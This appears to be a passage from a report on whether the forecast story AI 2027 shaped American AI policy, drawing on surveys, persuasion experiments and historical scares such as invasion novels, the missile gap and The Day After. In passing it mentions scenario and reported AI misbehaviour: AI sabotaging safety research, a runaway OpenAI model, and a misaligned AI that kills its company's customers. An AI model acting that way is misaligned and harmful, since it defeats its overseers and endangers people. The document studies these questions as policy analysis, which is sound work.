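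AI 2027 may also have made an existing race slightly faster. In that case, the same datacentres would exist without it, but some would have opened later. An investor who read the story in April 2025 might have invested in June instead of September, and a company could then have ordered its chips three months sooner. Evidence of this would be in investment memos, board minutes and revised schedules rather than in a list of policies, though researchers would have to separate the story's effect from those of rising sales and new models.

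A small acceleration might still matter if AI 2027 is right about how short the leads will be. If America moved a month faster and China did not react, America's two-month lead would grow to three months. If both moved a month faster, the lead would stay at two months, but everyone would have a month less to make the technology safe.

The story may instead have moved some readers towards restraint. Vance's public remarks partly fit this. In Paris in February 2025, before AI 2027 was published, he warned that heavy regulation could paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. In May, having read "the paper", he said he didn't know whether America could pause. But the two settings were very different, and the introduction to the Action Plan, released in July, quoted the Paris speech. If reading AI 2027 made him more cautious, the plan did not reflect that.

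Each of the three answers could be right for different people. AI 2027 might have had no effect on Ball, led an investor to move faster, and persuaded a senator's adviser to support inspections.

Drafts of the Action Plan would be the best way to find out what happened inside the government. Ball controlled the text and sent most agencies only the parts that concerned them, so he was running perhaps 20 to 40 negotiations at once. Comparing versions from March, late April and July would show whether anything about superintelligence, stolen models or a Chinese crash programme was added after AI 2027 came out, and who had asked for it. Emails might show why, but Ball points out that freedom of information law strongly affects what officials say, so some of the reasons may never have been written down.

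Changes in how officials talk could also help show the story's influence, but only if researchers looked for the right words. "Race" and "dominance" were already common before AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Stronger evidence would be an official starting to describe details from the story, such as AI that sabotages safety research or a two-month lead that tempts a committee to ignore its own experts. The official would have to start soon after reading the story, while colleagues who hadn't read it kept talking as before. An official who started to worry in August 2026 was more likely thinking about OpenAI's runaway model.

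If a published document doesn't mention AI 2027, that is only weak evidence that the story didn't influence it. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that the story influenced the Action Plan, and assumes that officials would have cited it in 20% of cases if it had influenced them and in 2% if it had not. Finding no citation lowers the estimate only to about 26%, because officials probably wouldn't have cited the story even if it had influenced them.

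The dates are more informative. If a nearly finished draft in late April is three times as likely without the story's influence as with it, the estimate falls again, to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one dated draft could be stronger evidence than many official reports that don't mention AI 2027. For the Action Plan, the most useful testimony would be Ball's account of whether he read the story that April and what, if anything, he then changed.

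## What do experiments and past arms races show about such warnings?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment using AI 2027 itself. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments on how people react to news of an AI race, and from historical cases in which a frightening story or forecast reached a government. Survey experiments randomly assign what participants read, so researchers can separate the effect of a text from what its readers already believed. But most participants are ordinary people with nothing at stake. The historical cases involve real governments, but nobody can rerun them without the story or forecast to see what would have changed.

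### Telling people about a race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. In one experiment, all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A comparison group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles. One article quoted a senior security official and said America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

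Participants then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on these results, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports that Americans weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so most people did not treat investment and cooperation as opposites.

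Only the Musk article clearly changed readers' views. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, though it is unclear from the chapter what this is a percentage of. The official's call to stay ahead of China had little effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that reading an argument for racing makes people want to race.

But the experiment can't test whether news of a race makes people more hawkish, which is the effect that most worries AI 2027's critics. All four groups, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was beginning, so comparing them would not show whether that news had an effect.

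The Musk result may also be partly luck, since the Hawking article warned of the same war and had much less effect. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. Missing answers are a less likely explanation, because the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that between 12% and 14% of each group gave no opinion.

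### When a rival goes first

A Gallup survey from the month after AI 2027 came out fits the critics' worry better. It found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI weapons and 48% opposed it. When asked about developing them if other nations did so first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that the survey covered 3,128 adults and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%. The headline names China, but the question was about other countries in general.

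About one in seven Americans therefore seems to want restraint only as long as rivals show it too, like a player in an assurance game. However, Gallup doesn't appear to have asked separate random groups the two questions, and people who have just opposed a weapon may take the follow-up as an invitation to reconsider.

Gallup also told people to assume that the rival had gone first, while a forecast only makes this seem more likely. If certainty raises support by 14 points, a story that made this seem 20 percentage points more likely might raise support by about three. This rough guess suggests that a story would have a much smaller effect than a confirmed Chinese programme.

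Mentioning China has less effect on support for safety rules. When asked a question that didn't mention China, 80% of Americans said they would keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed, Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* covers an April 2026 survey of 2,702 voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded that the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, but also found that only a minority wanted rapid development.

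Long before AI 2027, many Americans believed that China was strong in AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 45% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average, and 36% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. By June 2026, three times as many Americans thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew also found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important.

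People who know AI well may be more inclined to race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with tools such as ChatGPT cared more about American leadership in AI, even after controlling for age, sex and education. AI 2027's readers are probably more familiar with AI than most people. But the survey result is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for AI might lead people both to use the tools and to want America to win.

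Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what worried people want instead. Some conservative men shared JD Vance's worry that nothing would make China hold back if America regulated itself, but most of them saw this as a reason to support a binding international agreement.

Chinese opinion is harder to connect with the race. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and that people who considered AI very risky were more likely to want regulation. A frightening story might therefore increase support for rules in both China and the United States, although the study didn't test the effect of one. The Chinese public also has little influence over its government's AI programme.

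### Imagining the crisis

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment that used a scenario quite like AI 2027. The 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half had to imagine being the American president. In the scenario, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, Beijing is about to give it control of the armed forces, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate military strike. All the participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation in the next 100 years.

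| American and Chinese cooperation | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI** | 39% | 48% |
| **Mutual inspection of laboratories and datacentres** | 23% | 28% |
| **A robust mutual pause** | 13% | 19% |
| **Moving most research into a joint project** | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among those who had imagined the crisis. The paper's combined test gave a *p*-value of 0.040, meaning that differences this large would appear about 4% of the time by chance. Reading about the crisis seems to have made cooperation look more likely to the group as a whole, but 38% of them, or roughly eight people, still ordered the strike.

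A similar test on about 40 Americans found no significant change in attitudes to cooperation. Although 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals ordered the strike, the two groups supported cooperation about equally. Polls about cooperating with China may therefore predict poorly what people would do in an emergency.

Short timelines, the best-known feature of AI 2027, also seem to have little effect on what people want governments to do. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey of 2,440 American adults who read different accounts of how soon human-level AI might arrive. An early date made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but support for retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. The survey didn't ask about China, but it suggests that a date alone is a weak political message, at least for people with no particular interest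 in AI.

Detail can make a future easier to imagine without making it more persuasive. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people imagine living with the distant results of a policy. The system reliably made the future feel closer, but it changed attitudes less reliably. In one scenario about cuts to science funding, patients had to wait 14 months to see a specialist. The number helped participants imagine the wait, but some rejected it as unrealistic, especially for cancer. Readers of AI 2027 could reject dozens of its details in the same way, including the date in its title.

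### Does a disclaimer help?

Calling a story fiction doesn't usually stop it from influencing people. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this in 2000 by having students read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a child in a shopping mall. Students who became absorbed in the story were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted it, for example that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. The effect was about equally strong whether the researchers presented the story as fact or as fiction.

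General warnings have a similar weakness. In 2006 Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio put false facts into short stories and warned some readers that fiction writers often change facts. The warned readers still repeated the false facts in a quiz. Readers repeated fewer of them when they had to mark errors as they read, but most people don't make that much effort with a story they are enjoying.

Labeling political messages as AI-written has also had little measurable effect on how well they persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people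 changed their minds. In a separate survey of 3,861 Americans, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate but didn't change support for the policy.

A warning that somebody is about to try to persuade you may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. The warning partly protected them. One version also told them what the chatbot was trying to achieve in that conversation.

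These results apply only loosely to AI 2027, which its authors present as a serious forecast rather than fiction. Its footnotes and research supplements probably make it more convincing, and a reader who changes an estimate after checking them may be reasoning well. But the authors' statement that they are not recommending a race is a label about their intentions, and such labels had little effect in the experiments, even when everybody saw and believed them. The authors could have tried something closer to the chatbot warning, such as a note before the theft of Agent-2 telling readers that the coming chapters may make a race seem more inevitable than it is, though nobody has tested whether that would work.

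### British invasion stories

The first historical case is unusually direct because a novelist helped supply a government with evidence. In 1871 George Chesney, a British officer who wanted to stop further cuts to the armed forces, published *The Battle of Dorking*, in which a German army conquers England. By 1914 there were more than 400 invasion novels and stories, some by officers who thought the country needed their favourite tactic.

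The most famous was *The Invasion of 1910* by the journalist William Le Queux. Alfred Harmsworth, who owned the *Daily Mail*, commissioned it and began to serialise it in March 1906. In the novel, German troops land on the east coast and fight their way into London. Lord Roberts, a retired field marshal campaigning for compulsory military training, helped Le Queux plan the attack. Harmsworth rerouted the Germans through towns where he hoped to sell more newspapers, and dressed his London newspaper sellers as Prussian soldiers.

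The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, objected that the story would inflame opinion abroad and alarm people at home. AI 2027 has drawn a very similar complaint. The book did reach Germany, where an unauthorised translation changed the ending. Some early Chinese versions of AI 2027 similarly left out one of its endings.

Le Queux followed it with *Spies of the Kaiser* in 1909. Readers wrote to him about suspicious Germans, and he passed their letters to James Edmonds, who ran army counter-intelligence. Edmonds presented similar reports to a government committee that year. Its members concluded that Germany had an extensive spy network in Britain, and the government set up the Secret Service Bureau, which later became MI5 and MI6. Germany did have a few naval agents watching British ports, but not the army of hidden saboteurs in Le Queux's books.

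Historians disagree about how much the spy scare mattered. Some think it misled the committee badly. Others stress that the War Office had its own reasons for wanting a proper intelligence service and had employed William Melville, a retired police chief, on secret work since 1903. They also dispute how many of the spies the Bureau said it had caught in August 1914 were real.

Le Queux deserves little blame for the naval race with Germany. Germany had passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large fleet, and Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship that made older ones obsolete, a month before the serial began. Officials also checked the serial's main prediction and concluded in 1908, after Roberts had pressed for an inquiry, that Germany could not mount a large invasion while the Royal Navy controlled the sea.

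### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials believed a forecast of Soviet missile numbers that was about a hundred times too high. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following month, a panel called the Gaither committee warned President Eisenhower that America could soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack and urged him to spend far more on defence. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 the agencies had satellite photographs and cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still above the real number of about four.

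John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" as a senator in 1958 and again in his presidential campaign. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Eisenhower resisted much of the Gaither committee's advice but sped up several missile programmes.

In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no missile gap. The build-up continued anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A false forecast can therefore have lasting effects, because by the time anyone disproves it, people have factories, contracts and campaign promises to defend.

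Historians still argue about what Kennedy knew during the campaign, how many missiles he would have ordered without the scare, and how far the Americans provoked the Soviet build-up that followed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had well over 1,000 intercontinental missiles, so something like the original forecast came true a decade late. The reasons for the build-up included the American arsenal, the Soviet retreat over Cuba in 1962 and the ambitions of Soviet generals.

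Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake. In 1955 an air show in Moscow made their bomber fleet look much larger than it was, and the US Air Force responded by building a fleet that peaked at more than 2,500 bombers. Nikita Khrushchev later boasted about missiles he didn't have. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues more generally in an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) that domestic pressure can lock states into a competition as much as real strategic need can.

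### *The Day After*

The third case, *The Day After*, is the one people cite most often as proof that a frightening story can help slow an arms race. About 100 million people watched the film when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. It depicts a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact that turns nuclear, and most of it follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after the missiles hit. Viewers never learn for certain which side fired first.

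President Reagan saw *The Day After* at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed", and resolved to do everything possible to maintain a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Hawks and supporters of disarmament could each cite part of that resolution.

At first, relations got worse. American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast, and the Soviets walked out of talks on medium-range weapons. Reagan's speeches became more conciliatory in January 1984. In October 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly reached a sweeping agreement in Reykjavík before their talks collapsed, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles.

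Reagan's change of tone had many other possible causes. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in 1981 he had proposed banning the same class of missiles. A NATO exercise in November 1983 seems to have frightened some Soviet officials, and reports of their fear shook Reagan. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons. The film may have strengthened a conviction Reagan already held, but the treaty came four years later, after the Soviet Union had a new leader.

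The most quoted evidence of the influence of *The Day After* is false. Reagan is said to have sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram after the summit saying that the film had played a part, but Meyer later said that there was no such telegram. Researchers who polled Americans before and after the broadcast also found that their views on nuclear policy had barely moved.

### How AI 2027 compares

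| | The danger | Remedy on offer | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***The Invasion of 1910*** | Germany | Compulsory military training | The *Daily Mail* and Lord Roberts |
| **Missile gap** | The Soviet Union | More American missiles | The Air Force and Kennedy's campaign |
| ***The Day After*** | Nuclear war | None, beyond a plea to leaders | Anti-nuclear campaigners |
| **AI 2027** | China, then misaligned AI | None until July 2026 | Critics and advocates of safety, as far as anyone has shown |

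In the two cases that encouraged a build-up, the danger was a rival. In *The Day After*, it was the weapon itself, so having more weapons would not make viewers safer. AI 2027 contains both kinds of danger. It is closer to Le Queux for a reader who stops at the vote on Agent-4, but the race ending adds a danger like the one in *The Day After*.

Invasion novelists and missile experts also had a remedy that was easier to promote. Britain could train more soldiers and America could build more missiles on its own, but a treaty needs the other side's agreement. *The Day After* closes with the hope that leaders will "find the means to avert the fateful day", without suggesting how. But a large movement was already campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons when the film appeared, so alarmed viewers had something to join. AI 2027's readers had no comparable movement to join in April 2025, and its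 authors had not yet offered a plan.

The remedies offered with a warning can matter as much as the warning itself. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 57% wanted to ban local datacentres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was datacentres with safety rules. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but that doesn't explain the 19-point difference between two of its own questions. Officials who can imagine only racing or surrender might likewise choose differently if someone offered them a workable agreement. The same survey found 55% in favour of coordinating AI standards with allies and 26% against, though it is much easier to agree with an ally than with China.

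AI 2027 has so far been less useful than the older scares to people who could gain from them. Harmsworth used an invasion story to sell newspapers, and Kennedy won votes by warning of a missile gap. No public example has turned up of a technology company using AI 2027 in a similar way. The companies already had the older arguments about China that Transformer describes, and a story in which the leading company's AI kills its customers fits poorly with those arguments.

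These comparisons rest on three cases that people remember because something important happened afterwards. Hardly anyone studies the hundreds of other invasion stories, most of which had no visible effect on policy. One of the best tests of the genre's power is Le Queux's own *The Great War in England in 1897* (1894), in which France and Russia invade Britain and Germany comes to its rescue. The book went through eight editions, but Britain settled its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and fought alongside both against Germany in 1914.
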